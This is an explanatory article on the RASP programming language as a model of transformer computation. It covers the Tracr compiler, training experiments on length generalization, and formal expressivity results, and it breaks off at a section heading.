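# Thinking Like Transformers: the RASP language as a model of what transformers compute

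## The RASP language and how its programs become transformers

RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, is a small programming language for describing computations that a transformer can carry out. The transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed the language so that each operation corresponds to a part of the network. A RASP program for a task is therefore also a sketch of a transformer that performs it. Researchers have since used RASP and its variants to predict which tasks transformers learn well, to prove what transformers can and cannot compute, and to build test networks whose inner workings they know in advance.

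A RASP program and the methods for turning it into weights support only the claim that some setting of a transformer's weights performs the task. Training might never produce a network that behaves like the program, and a trained network that does might still work differently inside.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or single characters) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) defines the starting vector as the sum of a word embedding, which depends on the token, and a position embedding, which depends on its position. The network then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual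 stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. The result stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Information moves between positions only through attention. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. At every position, each head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. The score that position *i* gives to position *j* is the dot product of the query at *i* and the key at *j*. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each of position *i*'s scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head's output at *i* is the average of the values under those weights. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Most transformers also rescale the vectors using layer normalization.

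RASP originally assumed two-way attention, in which each position can read from the whole input. With causal attention, as in models that generate text one token at a time, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

Research on RASP often refers to length generalization, which means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in the training data. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, give the example of training on 10-digit additions and testing on 20-digit ones.

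### The operations of RASP

Recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences, read one token at a time and update an internal state as they go. In this they resemble finite automata, which are simple abstract machines with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. This similarity helped researchers extract automata from trained recurrent networks and use automata to analyse what different recurrent designs can do in practice. Weiss and colleagues wanted something comparable for transformers, which had no familiar abstract model. Automata fit transformers badly because a transformer processes all positions in the input at once, layer by layer, so an abstract model of it has to work on whole sequences.

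RASP does this with functions called s-ops (sequence operators). An s-op takes the input sequence and returns a sequence of the same length. The simplest, `tokens`, returns the input itself, and `indices` returns the positions, counted from 0. On the input "hi", `tokens` returns h, i and `indices` returns 0, 1.

Elementwise operations combine s-ops position by position. On "hi", `indices + 1` gives 1, 2. A conditional that keeps the token at even positions and writes a dash at odd ones turns "hello" into "h-l-o". These operations represent the feed-forward layers, and RASP sets no limit on how complicated they may be. The justification is a classic theorem that a large enough feed-forward network can approximate practically any function. The theorem does not guarantee that the network will be of reasonable size, so allowing any elementwise operation is one of the more generous idealizations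 in the language.

To bring together information from different positions, a program uses `select` and `aggregate`. The `select` operation takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "equal to" or "less than". It returns a selector, a true/false table with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. `aggregate` takes a selector and a sequence of values, and averages, in each row, the values in the selected columns. Suppose the keys are 0, 1, 2, the queries are 1, 2, 3, the comparison is "key less than query", and the values are 10, 20, 30:

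| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Average of selected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | true | false | false | 10 |
| Query 2 | true | true | false | 15 |
| Query 3 | true | true | true | 20 |

The selector stands for a head's attention pattern and `aggregate` for the averaging that follows. Where a row selects nothing, `aggregate` returns a default value, usually 0. Where it selects exactly one position, the value passes through unchanged, so a program can also move letters around without turning them into numbers. Reversing a sequence takes two lines:

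```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", the first position selects the last, the middle position selects itself, and the result is "yeh". Programs can also combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not", but these combinations are hard to implement in an actual network.

RASP lacks some common programming features, including loops whose number of iterations depends on the input. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot repeat a step as many times as a long input might require. Zhou and colleagues point out that generating text partly gets around this limit. The model runs once for each new token, and each run can read the tokens earlier runs produced, so the generation process acts as an outer loop.

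Selection is also strictly pairwise. Whether position 5 reads from position 2 depends only on the query at 5 and the key at 2, not on anything at positions 3 or 4, because an attention score is a function of one query and one key. This complicates matching a closing bracket to its partner, the nearest earlier opening bracket at the same depth. Whether an opening bracket is the nearest depends on what lies in between, which a selector cannot check. Weiss and colleagues' program therefore numbers the brackets at each depth first, then looks for the one whose number is one lower. The numbering requires an extra layer and two more heads. Real attention is somewhat less strict than RASP here, because softmax weights each position relative to the others, so a head can favour the highest-scoring candidate. Weiss and colleagues sketch an operation for this, `select_best`, but do not include it in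 RASP itself.

### Counting with averages

The last main operation, `selector_width`, counts how many positions each position has selected. Attention averages and has no direct way to add things up, but a program can build `selector_width` from the operations already described by using a BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token, a fixed symbol at the start of every input.

In the histogram task, each position should report how often its own token occurs. Suppose the input is "§hello", where § is the BOS token. Every position selects § and all positions that hold the same token as itself. The program then averages, over the selected positions, a sequence that is 1 at § and 0 elsewhere.

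An "l" selects three positions: § and both l's. The marker values there are 1, 0 and 0, and their average is 1/3. The inverse of 1/3 is 3, the number of selected positions. Subtracting 1 for § leaves 2, the number of l's in the word. An "h" selects § and itself, so the average is 1/2, the inverse is 2, and the count is 1. The counts for the five letters are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

The selecting and averaging take one attention head. Inverting and subtracting are elementwise, so the feed-forward network that follows does them. Without a BOS token, the count needs a second head. The program still forces every position to select position 0, but position 0 now holds an ordinary letter, and the second head checks whether that letter is a true match. Weiss and colleagues suggest that this could be one reason why trained transformers often attend to separator tokens, since a neutral position lets them count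 with fewer heads.

### From program to architecture

Tracing a RASP program from its inputs to its final s-op gives the outline of a transformer. Each `aggregate` becomes an attention head, which must be in a later layer than anything it depends on. Each elementwise operation goes into the feed-forward part of the earliest layer where all its inputs are available. If two aggregations in the same layer use the same selector, a single head can do both.

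The reversing program shows how the rule works. It needs the length of the input, which RASP must compute with the same inverse-of-an-average trick, over a selector that is true everywhere. This takes one head in the first layer. That layer's feed-forward network then calculates `length - indices - 1`, and a head in the second layer moves the tokens, so the program needs two layers with one head each. The double histogram, a harder task in which each position reports how many different tokens are as frequent as its own, compiles to two layers and three heads in total.

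These numbers are upper bounds, because a better program might need fewer layers and a trained network might use a shortcut that no one has written down. RASP does not predict the width of the residual stream. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes, most learned their tasks almost perfectly. "Thinking Like Transformers" only outlines compilation, and describes full compilation to concrete weights as "beyond the scope of this work".

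### Tracr: from architecture to weights

Two years later, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) supplied the missing step with *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer without training. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of compilers and language models, treats RASP and Tracr as the foundation of "neural compilation", the direct translation of programs into network parameters.

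The main example of Lindner and colleagues is a program called `frac_prevs`, which reports at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles it in six steps.

1. It turns the program into a graph. `tokens` and `indices` are the starting points, `frac_prevs` is the end point, and the intermediate results lie between them.
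2. It works out which values each s-op can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length beforehand. Here `is_x` is either 0 or 1, and on inputs of up to three tokens `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation into a block of network, independently of the rest. An elementwise operation on symbols becomes a feed-forward block that acts as a lookup table. One on numbers becomes an approximation in small steps, which Tracr fits around the values from step 2. A selector becomes the matrix that produces attention scores, and the matching `aggregate` becomes the matrix that carries values to the output.
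4. It assigns the blocks to layers, guided by the longest path from the input to each one. The method is a rule of thumb. It always gives a correct order but not always the smallest network.
5. It assembles the blocks around a shared residual stream, in which every s-op gets a subspace of its own, at right angles to all the others and reserved through the whole depth of the network.
6. It converts the result into ordinary weight matrices for queries, keys, values and outputs, merging blocks that run side by side in the same layer.

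The number of dimensions an s-op takes up in the residual stream depends on its encoding. A categorical s-op gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical s-op gets a single dimension that holds the number. Averaging requires the numerical encoding. The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input embeddings, including one for BOS and one that is always 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

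On the input BOS, x, a, c, x, the first attention layer does nothing, because the program needs a feed-forward step first and the architecture always begins with attention. The first feed-forward layer writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension at both x's. At each position after BOS, the second attention layer averages `is_x` over the current and earlier positions, excluding BOS, and writes the result into the last dimension, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The final feed-forward layer also does nothing.

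Attention can only approximate a true/false table, because softmax never gives any position a weight of exactly zero. Tracr gives selected pairs a score of 1 and all others 0, then multiplies every score by 100. This makes a selected position's weight *e*¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times that of an unselected one, so the unselected weights are effectively zero.

A row in which nothing is selected causes a different problem. All its scores are equal, so softmax would spread the weight evenly, as if every position were selected, according to DeepMind's documentation for the compiler. Tracr therefore gives BOS a score of one half before the scaling. If any other position scores 1, it outweighs BOS by a factor of *e*⁵⁰. If none does, BOS outweighs each of them by the same factor and receives nearly all the attention. For `selector_width`, the compiler raises the BOS score to 1, so every position always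 reads from it. The head then outputs 1/(1 + *w*), where *w* is the count, and a feed-forward layer recovers *w*, as in the histogram of "§hello".

### What Tracr had to change

Tracr accepts a slightly narrower language than the RASP of 2021. Every input must start with BOS, and every s-op must be labelled as categorical or numerical. The larger change is that programs may no longer join arbitrary selectors with "and" or "or".

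Lindner and colleagues explain the difficulty by supposing that one head adds up the scores of two selectors. A pair of positions that satisfies both gets 2, a pair that satisfies one gets 1, and a pair that satisfies neither gets 0. This works for "and" if BOS scores 1.5, because only the pairs at 2 beat it, and the scaled softmax then gives them nearly all the weight. For "or", the positions at 1 and at 2 should receive equal weight, but the scaling that makes the weight of a 0 negligible next to a 1 also makes the weight of a 1 negligible next to a 2. Lindner and colleagues also prove that when two selectors draw on separate parts of the residual stream, no score matrix yields their "or", except for selectors of a very restricted form.

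One head can therefore compute a single "and" or a single "not", which only flips the sign of the scores. These operations do not chain into longer formulas, because the "and" is correct only after the softmax and its raw scores cannot be used as input to another combination. The compiler therefore omits such combinations, except in simple cases where both selectors compare the same s-ops.

The programmer can work around this limitation by first building s-ops whose values are pairs, such as a token together with its position, and then writing one selector that compares the pairs. Any combination of selectors can take this form. However, pairing makes the network larger because the numbers of dimensions multiply. With 50 possible tokens and 50 positions, two separate s-ops need 100 dimensions in total, while the paired one needs 2,500. Pairing also requires extra feed-forward blocks, so a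 selector no longer corresponds neatly to one attention head.

A small rewrite can sometimes remove the need for a combined selector. The 2021 sorting program used one to break ties between equal items. The Tracr version adds a small multiple of each item's position to its sorting key, which makes all keys different, so a plain comparison is enough. With edits like this, Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the 2021 paper. They also added a causal setting, which changes what some programs compute. In this setting, `frac_prevs` no longer needs a selector for earlier positions, but the original program for `length` fails because it has to read later tokens.

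Tracr therefore turns RASP programs into real networks, but only of a particular kind. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) list three strong assumptions in RASP: attention spreads its weight equally over the selected positions and gives exactly zero to the rest, selectors can use any comparison, and feed-forward layers can compute anything. Tracr uses standard attention and standard feed-forward layers, but it requires a maximum input length, limits how programmers may write selectors, and does arithmetic only approximately. It also omits layer normalization. Yang and Chiang's own variant, C-RASP, compiles exactly and for inputs of any length, but it allows far fewer operations.

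Later compilers ease other limits. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) point out that Tracr's lookup tables can become very large when a function depends on several variables, since the table needs an entry for every combination of values. ALTA stores only the rules that a program uses. It also brings back loops by giving all layers the same weights and running as many layers as the input requires. Compiled networks still differ considerably from the models now in use. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) notes that Tracr assumes absolute position embeddings, constant bias terms in the feed-forward layers and no normalization, and that current open models such as Qwen 3.5 break these assumptions.

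## Training experiments: do transformers learn what RASP predicts?

A RASP program shows that a transformer of a certain size can represent a solution to a task. Weiss and colleagues also tested whether training produces one. They chose eight tasks: reversing a sequence, the histogram with and without a BOS token, the double histogram, sorting, listing tokens from most to least frequent, and two bracket tasks. The bracket tasks use the Dyck languages. Dyck-k is the set of correctly nested strings with k kinds of bracket. At each position, the network must report whether the brackets so far are balanced, could still become balanced, or can no longer be balanced.

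### Testing the predicted size

For each task, Weiss and colleagues trained four transformers with the number of layers and heads that its RASP program implies, on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens. The best of the four exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and reached 96.0% on the frequency list. They then trained smaller networks. Removing a layer also removes its heads, so as a control they trained shallower networks with twice as many heads per layer. The table gives average test accuracy in percent. It omits the histogram with BOS because that task's network has only one layer and one head and cannot be made smaller.

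| Task | Predicted size (layers, heads per layer) | At that size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, heads doubled | One head fewer per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2, 1 | 99.9 | 23.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 | 73.5 |
| Frequency list | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 2, 1 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 | – |
| Dyck-2 (with `select_best`) | 3, 1 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.1 | – |
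| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 | – |
| Histogram without BOS | 1, 2 | 99.9 | – | – | 91.9 |

Accuracy on reversing fell sharply without the second layer, and extra heads recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so two layers are probably close to the minimum for that task. Accuracy on sorting hardly changed, so the two layers in its RASP program were sufficient but not necessary. That program counts how many items are smaller than each one and then moves every item to its place, which works for any alphabet. But the test data contained only 100 different symbols, and the one-layer networks spread their attention fairly evenly over the input, which is enough to count every symbol. The network can then compute the symbol for each position from these counts, without further attention.

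A trained network may also reach similar accuracy by a different method. Weiss and colleagues compared the networks' attention with the programs' selectors and found a match for the histogram with BOS, a partial match for reversing, and none for the other six tasks. In reversing, the network's second-layer head read from the opposite end of the sequence, as the program does, but its first-layer head favoured the last position, whereas the program attends to all positions equally to compute the length.

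Thinking Like Transformers then trained one new network each for the double histogram, sorting and the frequency list, adding a penalty for attention that differed from the program's. All three networks passed 99% accuracy, with attention patterns close to the programs'. Training can therefore produce the program's method when the training signal specifies it, even though ordinary training usually produced a different one. Accuracy on the frequency list rose to 99.9%, but these networks trained for 250 passes through the data instead of 100, which may explain some of the gain.

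### RASP-L and its conjecture

These networks were trained and tested on the same range of lengths, so a method that fails beyond 100 tokens could still have scored well. Zhou and colleagues used a harder test, length generalization, in which the test inputs are longer than those in training. They asked whether RASP could predict which tasks transformers would generalize on.

The original RASP language is too permissive for that purpose. It allows elementwise operations of any complexity, which a network may be unable to learn. It also allows any arithmetic on positions, such as halving an index. A transformer can represent such operations, but possibly only with different weights for each input length. Position embeddings trained to support halving on 20-token inputs have no natural extension to 50 tokens.

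RASP-L, short for "learnable RASP", removes these features. All values are 8-bit integers. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but cannot do other arithmetic with positions. Attention is causal, and there are still no loops. The only addition is that `aggregate` can return the minimum or maximum of the selected values as well as their average.

The conjecture concerns transformers trained until they are nearly perfect on their training lengths. Such a transformer is likely to length-generalize if the task meets three conditions:

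- Realizability: a single transformer can compute the correct next token for inputs of every length.
- Simplicity: a RASP-L program can express that next-token rule.
- Diversity: the training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them while failing elsewhere.

The idea behind the conjecture is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data, so if that program is correct at all lengths, the network will be too. Zhou and colleagues offer this only as a plausible mechanism. They call the conjecture itself "phenomenological", meaning that it predicts behaviour. They do not claim that the learned weights resemble those of a compiled program.

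The experiments covered seven tasks, using small transformers trained from scratch on examples of every length from 1 up to a maximum. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers and writes out all the numbers from the first to the second. In the mode task, it outputs the most frequent token in a sequence, and in the parity task, it outputs whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

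| Task | Simple RASP-L program known? | Longest training example | Test length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | yes | 50 | 100 | nearly perfect |
| Mode | yes | 10 | 60 | median accuracy 50% |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | yes | 40 | 50 | perfect |
| Sorting | yes | 35 | 50 | strong |
| Copying, only two symbols | no | various | 50 | failure |
| Addition | no | various | 5 or more tokens beyond training | no better than chance |
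| Parity | no | various | 5 or more tokens beyond training | no better than chance |

Variety in training mattered as well. On counting, networks that trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all.

### Why copying can be easy or hard

The two copying tasks differ only in whether tokens repeat, and induction heads explain why that matters so much. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the circuit Elhage and colleagues described, a head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to a position whose recorded token matches the current one and copies the token at that position.

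Suppose the network has to copy "a c d b" and has already written "a c". In the prompt, the position holding d also stores that the previous token was c. An attention head at the current token, c, can therefore find d, and the network writes it next. This works at any length as long as each token occurs once in the prompt, and a short RASP-L program can express it.

The lookup fails on "a a b a" because a is followed by a in one place and by b in another. The network has to compute how far through the prompt it is, which requires the arithmetic on positions that RASP-L excludes.

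Other limits apply to parity and addition. The natural way to compute parity is to step through the input and flip a bit at every 1, which requires a loop. The network could instead add up all the 1s at once, but longer inputs produce sums larger than any in training. When adding two numbers, carries move from the last digit to the first, but the network has to output the first digit first. It also has to match up the digits of the two numbers, which again requires arithmetic on positions.

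The split in the table is clean, but Zhou and colleagues chose the tasks, and "no program known" means only that they could not write a simple one. They get stronger evidence by changing a task's format to make its program shorter or longer, then checking whether generalization changes too.

### Changing the format

In the addition experiments, each digit has a letter in front of it as an index hint, so 54 + 37 = 91 becomes "a5b4+a3b7>a9b1". An induction head can then find the matching digits by their letter. Another version also reverses the answer, to "b1a9". This shortens the program considerably, because each carry then depends only on the current digits and the answer digit just written.

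With index hints, networks using either order generalized to longer sums of random numbers. But random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so Zhou and colleagues also tested sums such as 381 + 619, where the carry passes through every digit. On 50-digit sums like this, most networks using the reversed order were perfect once training included sums of more than 40 digits, while networks using the normal order failed completely.

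The normal order does have a RASP-L program, but it is much longer. When Zhou and colleagues changed the training data so that carry chains of all lengths were equally common, networks trained on the normal order generalized too, even on the hardest sums. That fits the diversity condition, but it also makes the conjecture hard to refute, because a failure can mean either that the program is too long or that the data were too narrow. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say in advance how much variety a task needs or how far a network will generalize.

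The parity experiments used a scratchpad, a set of intermediate steps that the network writes before its answer. The input 00110 becomes "a0b0c1d1e0", and the network writes "+c-d+". It writes the label of each 1 in turn, followed by the updated parity, with + for even and - for odd, so each new token takes a single step. Some networks trained on up to 30 bits were perfect at 50 bits, as were all those trained on up to 40. A different scratchpad, which gave the sum of the bits modulo 10 before the answer, made training easier than no scratchpad did but produced no significant length generalization.

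On the mode task, networks learned more slowly and generalized much less well with a scratchpad that listed each token and its count, in ascending order of count, before the answer. This was true even when only the final answer was scored. A transformer can compare frequencies internally without writing them as numbers, so the list makes the program longer, though people might find it helpful. A scratchpad that did not require sorting the counts was also worse than no scratchpad.

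### A rival measure of simplicity

The conjecture depends on measuring simplicity in RASP-L. In 2023, Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues had proposed polynomial degree as the measure, with transformers learning the lowest-degree polynomial that fits their training data. Zhou and colleagues found a case where the two measures predict different behaviour.

The task is to decide whether 20 bits are all 1. In training, half the examples were all 1s and the rest had a single 0 somewhere in the first 15 positions, so the last five bits were always 1. A polynomial of lowest degree would ignore those five bits because they never vary. The shortest RASP-L solution is one line that searches the whole input for a 0, and leaving out the last five positions would make it longer.

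Half the test examples were all 1s, and the other half had a single 0 among the last five bits. The minimum-degree solution would answer "all 1s" every time and score 50%. The trained transformer scored 100%. Zhou and colleagues do not treat this as a refutation of the minimum-degree theory, since neither theory claims to cover every setting. But the result shows that a measure of simplicity designed for transformers can predict something that a general measure misses.

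They also ran networks trained on counting on random sequences unlike any in training, to look for signs that the networks follow the expected procedure. The networks almost always began with the correct first number and added one to the previous token. Most of their errors came from stopping too early. This is what one would expect from the RASP-L program, but it is evidence only about the networks' behaviour.

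The conjecture is about tasks, but how well a transformer generalizes also depends on its design. Zhou and colleagues used learned position embeddings. With rotary embeddings, a common alternative, their networks generalized less well on every task they tried. By contrast, *Repeat After Me* (2024) reports that transformers with a position encoding called Hard-ALiBi learned to copy sequences of up to 50 tokens and remained almost perfect up to 1,000.

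### A test on machine-generated programs

Seven tasks are a small sample, but *Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tested the conjecture on far more. Cheng automatically combined RASP-L operations into 1,382 programs on binary sequences, using a toolkit that keeps only the shortest of any programs with identical outputs. Cheng then chose 137 of these programs with varied outputs and trained a six-layer transformer on 10,000 examples of each.

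The networks were nearly perfect on their training lengths, but their average accuracy was close to zero at lengths 41–50 and 91–100. Cheng concludes that the results do not support the conjecture.

Some failures occurred because the network produced the right token the wrong number of times. Zhou and colleagues' mode task requires a one-token answer, and when Cheng reproduced it, accuracy was 98% at lengths 41–50 and 92% at 91–100. Cheng's own version required the answer to be repeated once for every input token, and accuracy fell to 0% in both ranges. It rose to 93% and 90% when the correct output length was supplied. About 13% of cases followed this pattern, and the rest failed for other reasons. Adding unique words to the sequences as landmarks, which should help an induction head find its place, made no difference.

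This may not have been a fair test, because the conjecture requires a short program for predicting the next token from the input and the output so far. Cheng's programs map a whole input to a whole output at once, but the network had to write that output token by token. A short program for the first task doesn't guarantee a short one for the second. For example, the shortest program in Cheng's grammar returns its input unchanged. Writing that output one token at a time means copying a string made up of two symbols, which is one of the tasks on which Zhou and colleagues expected transformers to fail, so a failure there supports the conjecture.

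The training data may also have been too narrow. Cheng's methods chapter gives training lengths of 21 to 30, which would leave out all short examples, although the results chapter treats lengths up to 20 as the training range. The toolkit's check for the shortest program does not establish whether the data meet the diversity condition. It removes longer programs whose output always matches a shorter program's, but the condition concerns shorter programs that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. The published code is also less restrictive than RASP-L, because it lets programs read later tokens and add or multiply positions as ordinary integers.

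The thesis therefore does not refute the conjecture as Zhou and colleagues stated it, but it shows that a short RASP-L program for a task, in the everyday sense, is a poor guide to length generalization. It also shows that a small change in output format can reduce accuracy from 98% to zero. A fairer test at this scale would need next-token programs for every task. Zhou and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and Cheng could not find a general way to generate them.

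### Adding loops

If parity fails because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, a network that can repeat its layers should do better. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this with a block of layers that runs as many times as the input requires. They define n-RASP-L as the class of tasks that can each be solved by running a single RASP-L program repeatedly. Parity on *n* bits takes *n* rounds of shifting the sequence by one place and combining it with the running result. Copying takes *n* rounds of shifting, and binary addition takes *n* + 1 rounds.

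Training used inputs, final answers and the number of rounds, but no intermediate steps. After training on inputs of up to about 20 digits, the looped network was nearly perfect on parity with more than 40 digits. It was also almost perfect on addition and on copying with repeats at 10 digits beyond the training range, where standard next-token networks failed. Fan and colleagues also had the network produce its whole output at once, but networks with that change and no loops did worse. The results support the explanation in terms of depth. However, the method requires knowing how many rounds each training example needs.

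### Pretrained language models

The results so far are for small networks trained on one task. Large language models have many more layers and are trained on enormous amounts of text, which might remove these limits. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues tested this in *Born a Transformer* (2025), using predictions from C-RASP extended with operations on positions. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive known account of length generalization.

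The experiments used copying and retrieval tasks. In retrieval, the model sees a sequence and a query token and must return the token just before or just after the query in the sequence. The theory predicts that models will generalize to longer sequences when tokens do not repeat. When tokens do repeat, it predicts that models will generalize when retrieving from the query's first occurrence, but not when retrieving from its last occurrence or when copying. Whether the model must return the token before or after the query should make no difference.

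Veitsman and colleagues first tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a few examples in the prompt and strings of up to 50 tokens. The results did not follow the theory closely. Forward copying was almost perfect even with repeated tokens. Retrieval from the first occurrence was poor, although it is learnable according to the theory. Every model was also better at returning the token after the query than the one before it, and at copying forwards than backwards.

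The predicted weakness appeared on longer text. When the models copied passages of Latin-style filler about 500 tokens long, their errors almost always began at a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the passage. At such a token, an induction head has more than one possible continuation.

Fine-tuning (further training on the task itself) made the model's behaviour match the theory. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. Accuracy stayed at 100% on every task with a program in the extended C-RASP and fell on every task without one. The difference between directions largely disappeared.

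They traced that difference to two kinds of head. Induction heads support forward copying, and "anti-induction" heads, which retrieve the preceding token, support backward copying. In the fine-tuned models, disabling induction heads reduced forward copying to zero but left backward copying intact. Disabling anti-induction heads did the reverse. Pretraining had apparently strengthened induction heads more than anti-induction heads, and fine-tuning could strengthen either.

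This evidence comes from one fairly small fine-tuned model, and Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether the limit matters for models trained on very long inputs. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) reports a similar failure in several pretrained models fine-tuned to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short strings, then dropped abruptly beyond a length that differed from model to model. The paper attributes the drop to a limit on how many different sequences a given transformer can produce, so failures to copy long strings do not by themselves show that a missing RASP program is the cause.

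## Proofs: what RASP and its formal variants can and cannot express

Only a proof can show that every network of some kind must fail on a task, because training experiments test only particular networks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav drew two theoretical conclusions from RASP in 2021. The first needs a qualification about network size, and their argument doesn't fully support the second.

### Two arguments from 2021

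Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that recognizes Dyck-k for any k, and presented it as the first demonstration that transformers can do this. The program computes the nesting depth at each position by subtracting the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. It then finds each closing bracket's partner and checks, with an elementwise test, that the two are of the same kind. Finally, it uses a count to detect any earlier mismatch or negative depth. A new kind of bracket only adds an entry to the list of valid pairs, so the program needs four layers with at most two heads each, whatever the value of k.

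The RASP program for Dyck languages is consistent with Michael Hahn's 2020 proof that transformers with hard attention cannot recognize even Dyck-2, because the two results concern different models. The program counts brackets by averaging over many positions, which RASP allows, while a head with hard attention reads only from its highest-scoring position.

Fixing the number of layers and heads also doesn't fix the network's size, because RASP doesn't specify the width of the vectors. The vectors have to distinguish k kinds of bracket and every possible depth. Since the depth can grow with the input, the network needs either wider vectors or more precise numbers as inputs get longer.

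The second argument concerns sparse attention, which saves computation by letting each head compare only some pairs of positions. Sorting *n* items by comparison takes at least order *n* log *n* steps, and RASP can sort any sequence with a fixed number of heads. Weiss and colleagues conclude that variants limited to order *n* log *n* pairs per head "incur a real loss in expressive power".

A lower bound of order *n* log *n* cannot rule out a method that performs that many operations. For 1,024 items, comparison sorting needs about 8,800 comparisons in the worst case. A full attention head scores about a million pairs, and a sparse head with *n* log₂ *n* pairs scores 10,240, which is also above the bound. The sparse head might still be unable to sort, for example because its fixed pattern leaves out pairs it needs, but showing this would require a separate proof.

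The bound matters more for variants limited to order *n* pairs, but even there it applies only to sorting by comparison. The one-layer networks in the 2021 experiments appear to have sorted by counting symbols, which requires no comparisons between items.

### Why RASP is a poor basis for impossibility proofs

In the original RASP, parity takes two lines:

```
ones   = selector_width(select(tokens, "1", ==))
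parity = ones % 2
```

RASP can express parity, but the transformers that Zhou and colleagues trained on it did no better than chance on inputs longer than those in training. RASP doesn't reflect this difficulty because it allows any elementwise function, including one that gives the remainder when an arbitrarily large number is divided by two.

Taken literally, this freedom removes almost every limit on what RASP can express. Suppose each position holds a digit. A program can divide the digit at position *i* by 10 to the power *i*, average the results over the whole input and multiply by the length. For the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, this gives 1.011, which contains the entire input. RASP allows any function of that number, so one round of attention would be enough for every task.

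A real network could not store such a number for long inputs, but RASP does not specify the precision of its values or how position embeddings should work on inputs of unlimited length. RASP-L restricts both. However, *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, which makes it hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program.

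### B-RASP and C-RASP

B-RASP is a later, stricter variant of RASP in which every value is true or false and attention selects a single position. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) uses B-RASP to determine which languages transformers with hard attention and masking can recognize. Star-free languages are those that can be built from finite sets of strings by union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. They exclude parity. The proof relies on the fact that each head copies from one position, which limits a given network to finitely many different vectors, however long the input. A fixed number of true/false values can therefore represent all of them.

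Softmax attention can also average over many positions. Yang and Chiang's C-RASP captures this ability through counting. A C-RASP program computes a true/false value or a whole number at every position, using these operations:

| Operation | Result at position *i* |
|---|---|
| Symbol test | whether the symbol at *i* is, for example, "(" |
| Logic | "and", "or" or "not" applied to true/false values at *i* |
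| Counting | how many positions up to and including *i* meet a condition |
| Arithmetic | a constant, a sum or difference of counts, or a choice between two counts |
| Comparison | whether one count is smaller than, equal to or larger than another |

The program accepts a string if its last true/false value is true at the final position. Unlike a RASP selector, the condition in a count cannot depend on the position where the count is computed. A program can still count each symbol separately, because the alphabet is finite, but it cannot count all brackets at the same depth as the current position if depth is unlimited.

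For Dyck-1, a program only has to check that the totals match and that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones along the way:

```
opens      = number of "(" so far
closes     = number of ")" so far
broken     = closes > opens
violations = number of positions so far where broken is true
balanced   = (opens == closes) and (violations == 0)
```

On the string "())(()", the program computes:

| | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
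|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `opens` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| `closes` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| `broken` | false | false | true | false | false | false |
| `violations` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The totals match at the end, but `violations` is 1, so the program rejects the string. The program has depth 2, because `violations` counts a condition that itself depends on counts. Depth 1 would not be enough, because a depth-1 program can use only the total counts and the last symbol, which are the same for "())(()" as for the balanced string "()()()".

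### The equivalence with transformers

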